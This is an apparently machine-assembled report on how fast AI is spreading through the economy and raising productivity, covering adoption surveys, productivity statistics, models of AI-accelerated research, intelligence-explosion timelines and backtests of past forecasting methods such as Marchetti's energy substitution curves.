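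"The Productivity J-Curve" found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing before ChatGPT's release. As a rough rule for later years, measured growth is too low by about the annual rise in hidden AI investment as a share of output. If that share rises from 1% to 2% over two years, measured growth is about half a point a year too low. Nobody knows how large this investment is, so people can easily blame the J-curve for any disappointing statistic. That explanation should come with evidence of the investment, such as staff time spent on training and redesigning work.

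### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Most surveys count a firm as an AI user whether one employee asked a chatbot a question last week or the firm has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents. Only the firm that rebuilt its customer service resembles a 1920s factory with unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor.

The longest American series on firms' AI use comes from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function instead. The share on this broader question rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

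The two questions show different levels of AI use, but adoption is growing at the same speed on both. On the Fisher–Pry scale, where a logistic curve becomes a straight line, both series rise by about 0.5 a year, which corresponds to a width of two years. Factory electrification rose by about 0.17 a year between 1899 and 1904, a third as fast. If every firm eventually uses AI, half will be using it for some function by about the end of 2028, and half will be using it to produce goods or services by about 2030. If only 60% of firms ever use it for any function, adoption will reach its midpoint, 30% of firms, in the spring of 2027. Each estimate rests on two data points.

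Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI. Among those with at least 250 employees, use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey had seemed to show their adoption falling, from about 14% to 12%. Within months, it was clear that this dip was not the top of the S-curve. The next results will also need careful interpretation, because from 19 October 2026 the survey's questions use the term "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires.

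Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The Census Bureau's figure is lower partly because it gives all firms equal weight, regardless of size. Weighting them by employment raises the estimate for late 2025 and early 2026 from 18% to 32%, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the samples and in what counts as active use.

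Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly. Use is also light. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI regularly, but executives average only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

Many firms have adopted AI, but there is little sign yet that they have reorganised around it the way factories eventually reorganised around electric motors. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Two-thirds of the adopters in the Bureau's data mainly use AI to assist with existing tasks. Kemp (2026) reports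 in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

American output per hour rose 2.1% in 2025, according to *Productivity Increased in Q4*, Used Car News' reprint of the official release. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

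That quarterly figure is weak evidence of an AI boom. The bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and growth in the second quarter was 2.1%. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that quarterly figures are volatile and that economists still describe large gains from AI as something they expect.

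| Period | Growth in US output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Productivity growth has recovered from the slow 2010s, but only to its long-run average. The recovery also includes 2020, when the pandemic closed many restaurants and shops, which raised average output per hour among those still working. In manufacturing, where electricity had a large effect, productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019.

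AI could be raising productivity by too little to detect in the statistics. If 28% of employees used AI for 1.5 hours a week and got twice as much done in that time, national output per hour would be about 1% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add 0.35 points a year to productivity growth, far less than the 1.3 points by which the bureau revised its figure for a single quarter. Productivity statistics can confirm a large effect of AI only after it has lasted for some years, so surveys of firms should show it first.

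### Slow and fast diffusion

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the best-known case that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning they expect it to spread the way electricity and computers did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the products built on it, early adoption, and the adaptation of people and institutions. Language models belong to the first stage and AI code editors to the second. Tests of models measure progress in the first stage and don't show whether the products are useful. A summary of the essay, published under the same title, lists what slows the later stages: safety requirements, organisational change and the need for institutions to adjust.

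Those who expect faster change point to exponential gains in capability and to AI that improves itself. They also argue that AI can spread quickly because its users need little new equipment. Firms can reach it over the internet from computers they already own, and someone else owns the expensive data centres. They add that AI can help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or by training the staff.

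The argument about equipment explains why people started using AI so quickly, but it may not predict how quickly AI will change their work. Personal computers were easy to install on existing desks, and firms bought them in large numbers in the 1980s, but work changed slowly. According to David, firms began with whatever required the least reorganisation, such as better-looking letters and reports. Formatting, file storage and fixing problems could use up the time that staff saved, although he did not think this was the average experience.

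The argument that AI can help with its own adoption is stronger, because earlier technologies could not do this. An electric motor could not redesign the factory it was installed in. In David's account, one cause of delay was a shortage of engineers and architects who knew how to redesign factories, and AI agents could relieve the equivalent shortage today. They can do less about delays caused by regulators, liability for mistakes or managers protecting their departments. The speed of diffusion will therefore probably differ greatly between industries. Software will probably reorganise early and hospitals late, even though health care businesses already report slightly more AI use than the average American business.

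New firms could shorten the lag further, since they have no old way of working to replace. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms. The factories of the 1920s suggest that forecasters should track how much of an industry's output comes from firms that began with AI, as well as how many old firms have adopted it.

Few people on either side made testable predictions for 2026. Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Agents now do long software tasks, but even inside OpenAI they failed at about half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so that condition is at most partly met. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Nine in ten executives had seen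 no such change by early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's view has been more accurate so far, but a forecast of slow change over decades is easy to get right in its first two years.

Productivity data from 2026 could not show whether AI will spread through the economy slowly or quickly, because adoption along an S-curve adds almost nothing to growth at first in either case. Let s be the share of the economy's work that firms have reorganised around AI, and g the productivity gain on that work. AI then adds roughly g times the yearly increase in s to productivity growth. If g is 25% and s eventually reaches 50%, the total gain is 12.5%. AI adds about 0.4 percentage points a year on average if this takes thirty years, and about 1.6 if it takes eight. The slow path would be hard to see in the statistics at any stage, while the fast one would bring several years of growth well above the long-run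 average, probably before 2032.

The executives predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year, which is closer to the slow path.

### The record of productivity forecasts

In his 1990 article, David argued that it was too early to give up on a computer-driven rise in productivity, but he gave no date for it. He was right. Growth in American output per hour rose from roughly 1.5% a year between the early 1970s and 1995 to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. In January 2000, during this surge, he still called himself a "cautious optimist" and wrote that a strong recovery might well come but was not guaranteed.

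The surge does not prove that David's explanation was correct, because it also fits a simpler one that he reports. The economist Daniel Sichel calculated that computers and software made up so small a part of the economy that they could add only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. On this account, productivity rose later partly because firms had bought many more computers, whether or not they had reorganised.

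The analogy failed as a guide to timing. David observed that 1900 was as far from Edison's first power stations as 1990 was from the first microprocessors. On that parallel, the equivalent of the 1920s would have been about 2009 to 2019, but productivity grew only 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, one of the slowest stretches since World War II. The computer surge came more than a decade earlier than the analogy implied and ended in 2004, about five years before the fastest growth should have begun.

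David and Wright had warned in 1999 against this use of their work. They argued that the history of electricity showed it was too soon to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge had to come or what path it would take. They named some promising signs, including specialised hand-held devices, company networks built on internet technology, and working from home. All three spread widely over the next two decades, but productivity growth still slowed, so even a correct forecast of adoption was not enough to predict the economic result.

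The current test is a bet between Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of the J-curve study, and Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who argues that recent inventions matter less than those of the early twentieth century. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private non-farm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead of Gordon. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year up to the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to grow by only about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade for him to win. If growth fell back to the 1.5% of the 2010s, the ten-year average would still be about 2.0%. Gordon can now win only if growth slows severely or past data are revised down by a large amount.

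Brynjolfsson could win the bet and still be wrong about AI, because the terms count productivity growth from any source and part of his lead dates from before ChatGPT. A better test would compare industries, as David and Wright did for electricity. If AI is responsible for the growth, productivity should rise most in the industries whose firms have done the most to reorganise their work around it.

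## Predicting what kind of gains come next

Besides predicting how fast AI will spread through the economy, forecasters have to work out how long it will keep raising productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) approaches this question by comparing generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Electric light made workplaces safer and helped workers see what they were doing. Productivity rose as firms installed it, but once they all had it, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than it had before electric light.

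The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, represents general-purpose technologies. It led to further inventions, such as flexible factory layouts and electric arc furnaces. Each brought its own light-bulb effect, and together they kept growth high for longer.

The compound microscope made scientists more productive, so new ideas arrived faster. Economists call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention". According to Baily and colleagues, these inventions raise productivity growth for a sustained period because they make research cheaper.

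Suppose an invention raises output per hour by 10% over twenty years. If it is a light bulb, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth for those two decades and nothing after that. A dynamo might also prompt a new application every ten years, each raising output per hour by another 5% over twenty years. Growth would then still be about half a point higher in the third and fourth decades, and it would stay higher as long as new applications kept coming.

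Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their best evidence that it is a dynamo is how quickly the technology has improved. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. The price of graphics chips fell from $1,163 per trillion calculations a second in 2007 to $20 in 2024. They leave out gains that came only from spending more on larger models, because productivity rises only when the same inputs produce more.

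They also find many inventions built around generative AI, including coding assistants, software agents and tools that connect models to robots. Their evidence was weakest on adoption, since only about 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025. That evidence has become stronger as firms' use of AI has grown.

The evidence for the microscope shows that researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover with it. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI near words such as "research" or "discover" on investor calls. In data from Anthropic, scientists' share of requests to the chatbot Claude was 7.1 times their share of employment. But Anthropic classified requests by task and divided each task's requests among the occupations that perform it, so programmers' requests could be counted as scientists'. Only 0.9% of requests were for tasks directly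 related to scientific discovery.

A third indicator, the number of AI patents, measures research on AI more than research done with it. Baily and colleagues link a rise in these patents that began in 2018 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. But American patents usually take about two years from application to approval, so inventors had probably filed many of the 2018 patents before the transformer existed.

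Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity noticeably, though the size and timing of the gains could vary widely. They also say the gains from earlier machine learning may be running out. If so, generative AI would have to replace those gains before it could raise growth above its recent rate.

### Tests with papers, patents and job advertisements

Other researchers have tested whether AI behaves like a general-purpose technology, mostly with data from before ChatGPT. Some studies use research papers to test whether a technique spreads beyond the field that invented it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) identified deep learning papers on a large preprint site and found rapid growth and spread into new fields, as the definition requires. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) found that by 2015 most publications on machine learning came from outside computer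 science. Papers can show that scientists in many fields have adopted a method, but industry may not adopt it.

Patents are closer to commercial use. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, studied American patents from 1990 to 2019. They measured growth in AI patents, the range of fields that cited them and the range of fields in which examiners classified them. Their score for the range of citing fields is:

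generality = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of citations that come from field j. The score is 0 if one field supplies all the citations and 0.75 if four fields supply equal shares.

Hötte and colleagues ran these tests on four different definitions of an AI patent:

| How the AI patents were identified | Number of patents | Trend in the last years of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the text | 67,187 | Growth speeding up |
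| Method of the World Intellectual Property Organization | 158,652 | Growth speeding up |
| Citations of AI research papers | 178,004 | Growth slowing |
| Machine-learning classifier of the US patent office | 595,047 | Growth slowing |

AI showed the expected features under every definition. Its growth and generality were strongest under the keyword method, and its features were weakest overall under the patent office's method. Other proposed general-purpose technologies showed similar trends, and all of them scored higher than the average American patent.

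The result is reassuring about the label, but it is a problem for anyone fitting an S-curve to AI patents. At least one of the four methods identified 735,565 patents as AI, but all four identified only about 10,000 of these (1.36%). A forecaster in 2019 could have found that AI invention was levelling off or taking off, depending on which definition of an AI patent they used.

Job advertisements show which skills employers are willing to pay for, and researchers can collect them soon after a technology appears. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) used them to compare emerging technologies and found that a cluster of machine learning and data science technologies was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues report that about 4% of American job advertisements mentioned AI-related skills in 2025. The share was at most 2% until about 2017, rose before generative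 AI was in practical use, and has increased only modestly since. Advertisements miss workers who use a chatbot in a job that does not require it, so AI may be spreading faster than this modest increase suggests.

### Is the category too loose?

In a 2008 paper, the economic historian Alexander Field asked whether economic history needs the concept of general-purpose technologies. He and other critics object that the criteria are loose enough for many inventions to qualify, and that historians apply the label after they know which inventions mattered. Goldfarb and colleagues also complain that most existing tests rely on hindsight.

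The best-known list of general-purpose technologies comes from a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. Its 24 entries range from the domestication of plants to the internet, and include ways of organising work such as the factory system and lean production. The list also includes nanotechnology, which they expected to transform the economy sometime this century but which has not done so after more than twenty years.

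Electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, has failed one of the tests. Moser and Nicholas (2004) used later patent citations to measure the generality of American inventions from the 1920s, and found electrical inventions less general than chemical ones. Either electricity is a worse example than economists assume, or patent citations miss much of what makes a technology general-purpose. The second seems more likely, because a factory owner who rearranges machines around electric motors usually files no patent. If so, the patent evidence for AI is weaker too.

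In a 2018 review replying to the critics, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar define a general-purpose technology by its technical characteristics, such as how many uses it has, rather than by its effect on productivity. We should expect borderline cases in any classification of things that evolve. In their view, many tests fail because researchers look for a surge in productivity that the theory doesn't predict.

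This answers the objection about hindsight, since an observer can count a technology's uses before its economic effects appear. But it makes the label less useful for forecasting. If general-purpose technologies need not raise productivity growth, a forecaster can't work out how much growth to expect from the fact that AI is one. The number of new products built around AI, and how much each one saves, would be more informative.

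### When AI speeds up AI research

The wave models in earlier sections treat research effort as something outside the wave. If AI does part of the research that improves AI, the wave's own height affects how fast it rises. Economists describe technical progress with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = c × R × A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. φ is positive if past discoveries provide better tools and ideas, and negative if they mainly use up the easy discoveries.

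Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × R × A^(φ−1). If research effort is fixed, there are three cases:

- **φ below 1:** percentage growth slows, though technology keeps improving.
- **φ equal to 1:** growth is exponential.
- **φ above 1:** growth accelerates, and the formula reaches infinity after 1/((φ − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate.

If research effort rises with the level of technology, so that R is proportional to A^s, the equation keeps its form but the exponent becomes φ + s. Progress that would slow with a fixed number of researchers can therefore accelerate if better technology adds enough research effort. Each case in the table starts at a technology level of 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year.

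| Year | φ + s = 0.5 | φ + s = 1 | φ + s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

The last column becomes infinite in year 20. The three paths are still within about 14% of each other after five years, so early data are as little help in estimating this exponent as in estimating a ceiling.

Most past technologies fit the slowing case, and they kept improving because firms and governments hired more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2.1 for the American economy as a whole.

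Suppose AI doubles c once, making every researcher permanently twice as productive. Growth doubles at first, but ideas then become harder to find sooner. If research effort grows by 4% a year, half of the extra growth is gone after about ten years. In the long run, technology is 2^(1/(1−φ)) times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That is 32 times with the value of φ for chips, but only 1.25 times with the value for the whole economy. Unless φ is at least 1, a microscope that improves only once therefore has the same lasting effect as a large light bulb, raising the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. AI is different because it keeps improving, partly with its own help.

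For AI research, A could be the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But in Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the labour without adding computing power for experiments raises research effort by only 41%, so s is 0.5. Progress then accelerates only if φ is above 0.5. If experiments are harder to replace with labour than the model assumes, s falls towards zero as AI labour becomes plentiful, and the acceleration fades.

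Spending on coding agents also leaves less money for experiments. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on these agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend nearly $6 million over a year of 250 working days.

The equation has no ceiling. Multiplying its right-hand side by 1 − A/K adds a ceiling at K, and if φ + s equals 1, the result is the logistic curve from the start of this report. Growth is fastest at (φ + s)/(1 + φ + s) of the ceiling: 33% if the sum is 0.5, 50% if it is 1 and 60% if it is 1.5. A wave that speeds up its own research rises more steeply and starts to slow closer to its ceiling. If the sum is above 1, someone who assumes that half of the gain is still to come when growth is fastest will expect too much.

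Faster research could also bring the next wave forward. An average gap of 28 years between past AI waves implies a 30% chance of a new one within ten years, and an average gap of 15 years implies a 49% chance. If AI made research twice as fast and the gaps halved, those chances would rise to 51% and 74%.

### Evidence of feedback so far

A small randomised experiment gives direct evidence that better AI makes research faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

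This pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also tested only one task, whose result anyone can measure with a clock. A project that begins with choosing what to study could gain much less.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly thanks to AI, is broader but depends on evidence that outsiders can't see. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Cotra points out that even keeping the present pace will require more and more help from AI, because easy discoveries run out sooner while the company's human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate. In terms of the equation, Cotra assumes that φ is below 1 and that s has to compensate.

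### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked for acceleration over a much longer period. In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), he fitted a few exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The best-known version has three modes: hunting, when output doubled about every 250,000 years; farming, when it doubled about every 1,000 years; and industry, when it doubled about every 15 years.

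Unlike an S-curve, a mode does not level off. A faster mode starts small inside the old economy, grows until it dominates, and sets a new growth rate. If the next step were as large as either of the previous two, world output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a mode could appear within a century.

The pattern of past growth modes supports predictions only weakly. It has only two transitions, and nobody measured output for most of the period, so the early figures are rough reconstructions from population. The theory also does not identify the technology behind the next mode. It is mainly useful to an AI forecast as a reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent.

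A single equation for accelerating growth can describe much of the same history. More people had more ideas, those ideas improved technology, and better technology fed more people, so population growth sped up. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over eight billion. The feedback weakened within about ten years of the forecast because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. R stopped rising with A, although technology kept improving.

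In AI research, the link between better models and more useful research could weaken if chips, electricity, money or good research questions run short. An accelerating curve fitted to past progress would not predict this.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", now expects this feedback to become very strong within a year or so. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

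Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
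| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

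The dates agree well, but the methods are not independent, because all of them rely on recent data from or about Anthropic. If the speed-up came mainly from the company's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggested, most of the estimates would move later. Another problem is that the full model uses only runs to which it had assigned a very low probability, and several assumptions may be extreme at once in such runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved back.

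OpenAI's own target is a little later. In September 2026 it said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, argued for a much longer wait in his April 2025 essay "The case for multi-decade AI timelines". He doubted that AI labour could speed up software research much without more computing power for experiments.

The two sides differ over how much human work and experimental computing power remain essential as AI improves. On Erdil's view, the faster coding from each new model will add less and less progress. The AI Futures Project's view implies a speed-up from AI well above 1.7 by mid-2027, so the disagreement may be settled soon.

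### Checkable work and judgement

Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a code test can return one within minutes, so a company can run thousands of rounds a year. By contrast, a new research direction may take months to show results, and experts may still disagree about them.

The acceleration that Epoch AI measured in programming and mathematics fits this pattern, but there are exceptions. In 2025, models' time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Many of these computer-use tasks are easy to check automatically, but models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Automatic checking helps only when a model already succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts.

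METR added tasks that require judgement to its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results, citing MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

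Models are nonetheless improving at designing tests. METR rated recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article does not explain how a design can be above the bar without being useful, so METR may have used two different standards. The ratings have too few levels to calculate a doubling time from this change. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

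How much this matters depends on the share of research that needs human judgement. If people must do a fraction h of the work and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If people still do 20% of the work and AI makes the rest 12 times as fast, research speeds up 3.75 times. Even with infinitely fast AI, the speedup could not exceed fivefold. For Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers are working about ten times as fast to be right, human judgement must take up less than a tenth of the original work.

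According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. These decisions may take few hours, but they can delay all the work that follows. Faster experiments can partly make up for poor judgement, because a team that can test a hundred ideas has less need to pick the best one in advance. This works for small experiments, such as improving a short training run, but much less well for the largest, which can occupy a company's computers for months.

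### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Trends in AI's current skills don't cover the skills it has yet to acquire. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that most of AI's future economic value will come from skills it still lacks. Forecasters who extrapolate from current skills will therefore greatly underestimate that value.

He gives several examples of this mistake. Frey and Osborne assumed in 2013 that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning removed that requirement. A popular account from the late 2010s then described AI as cheap prediction, just before models that write and draw became widespread. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's main abilities that did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Hanson made a similar mistake in 2012, when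 he asked experts how far AI had come in twenty years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away.

Erdil applies the same criticism to a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who concluded in 2024 that AI would raise American output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation in four steps:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
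2. Automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 30%. Labour is half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15%, which is a productivity gain of about 17.6%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%.

He considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of the language models of the time. But the first two steps hold AI's abilities and costs fixed for ten years. If new skills raised the share of affected tasks to 50% and cheaper models made automation worthwhile for 80% of them, the same formula would give about 7%, though the 2024 data could not show whether this would happen.

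For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil recommends starting from what the human brain needs to learn them. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power to run and train models that match a brain, and enough data for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between 10^30 operations, an upper limit on what AI developers have used so far, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in this range is equally likely and total computing power grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

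The calculation at least gives new abilities a probability above zero, unlike an extrapolated trend. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed range. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, the same method would give 50%.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at a basic level. His argument also implies that AI should match people at science sooner than at manual work, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine vision and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning. In a widely cited 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist language models. OpenAI's automated research intern suggests that Erdil was closer to the truth.

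## Checking the method against past forecasts

Erdil's examples show that careful people can be badly wrong when they extrapolate, but every forecasting method sometimes fails. A forecaster choosing a method needs to know how often it fails, by how much, and whether a simpler method would have done better. Researchers try to find out with backtests, in which they apply a method using only the data available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened.

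A fair backtest fixes the formula, the starting year and the grouping of technologies in advance, because someone who picks these after seeing the outcome can make almost any curve fit. The test uses only what people knew at the time, which rules out settings tuned on the full history. It includes technologies that stalled or disappeared as well as successes, and it compares the method with a simple rival, such as a forecast of no change. Ten forecasts for one technology from ten consecutive years mostly share the same errors, so counting them separately can overstate the evidence.

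Forecasts published in advance avoid some of these problems because nobody can adjust them later. But there are few of them, and the famous ones are not a random sample.

### Energy substitution curves

The best-known published forecasts come from energy research at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975) wrote that he would use the model to make forecasts and to check the goals of energy research. In the full version, from 1979, each new energy source gains market share along a logistic curve, peaks and then declines along another. Only one source is near its peak at any time, and its share is what remains after subtracting the others. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world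 market.

In an early backtest, the model's developers used only data from 1900 to 1920 to project the energy shares of wood, coal, oil and gas for the next 50 years. The largest error was about 7 percentage points, for gas, despite a depression and a world war. This is impressive, but they had worked out the model's rules from cases whose outcomes they already knew.

Their forecasts for the following decades contradicted most others of the time. They expected coal to disappear fairly quickly, natural gas to become very important, and solar, geothermal and fusion energy to stay negligible for 50 years. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2007) compared Marchetti's curves with the actual shares at the end of the century. The last column of the table gives the International Energy Agency's figures for 1973 as a simple alternative forecast.

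| Fuel | Marchetti's forecast for about 2000 | Actual share | Share in 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 46% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 16% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Marchetti's errors average 18 percentage points. Assuming that the 1973 shares would last would have given an average error of about 6 points. The statistics define the shares slightly differently, but not enough to change which forecast was more accurate.

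The energy scholar Vaclav Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. After 1973, Smil wrote, "many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale", and each fuel's share became largely stable. His suggested causes included a worldwide return to coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and rising efficiency in China. He adds in his essay *Moore’s Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* that gas supplied about 24% of the world's commercial energy in 2008, less than half the share that forecasters had predicted in the early 1980s.

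Supporters of the model took a long time to accept this. Modis (2024) reports in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* that they generally dismissed the deviations as temporary, and that the institute was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002. Modis, himself a leading advocate of logistic forecasting, extended a 1987 version of Marchetti's chart to 2020 and concluded that the model is "unquestionably no longer valid". He also found that coal and gas had begun to deviate from their curves in the mid-1960s, about ten years before Marchetti's first forecast.

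Both critics then repaired the model. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas and counted energy saved through efficiency as another competing source. Modis combined oil with coal and started the data in 1965. Each repair produces fairly straight lines on the Fisher–Pry scale again, but they are inconsistent about where oil belongs. Because the researchers chose both repairs after the original model had failed, only new data can test them. So far, Modis's prediction that solar would overtake wind around 2024 looks about right. Wagenvoort puts that year's output at about 1,900 terawatt-hours for solar and just over 2,000 for wind.

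Marchetti and Nakicenovic's most accurate figure, a cautious 6% share for nuclear power in 2000, depended least on their model. It came from official construction plans and was roughly right. But a logistic curve through 1% in the early 1970s and 6% in 2000 reaches about 19% by 2020, when the actual share was about 4%.

### Milestones of history

Modis has also fitted logistic curves to history as a whole. In 2002 he took 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to that time, so closely spaced milestones mean complexity is growing fast. He fitted a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of a logistic function. He concluded that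 complexity was growing about as fast as it ever would, so later milestones should come further and further apart.

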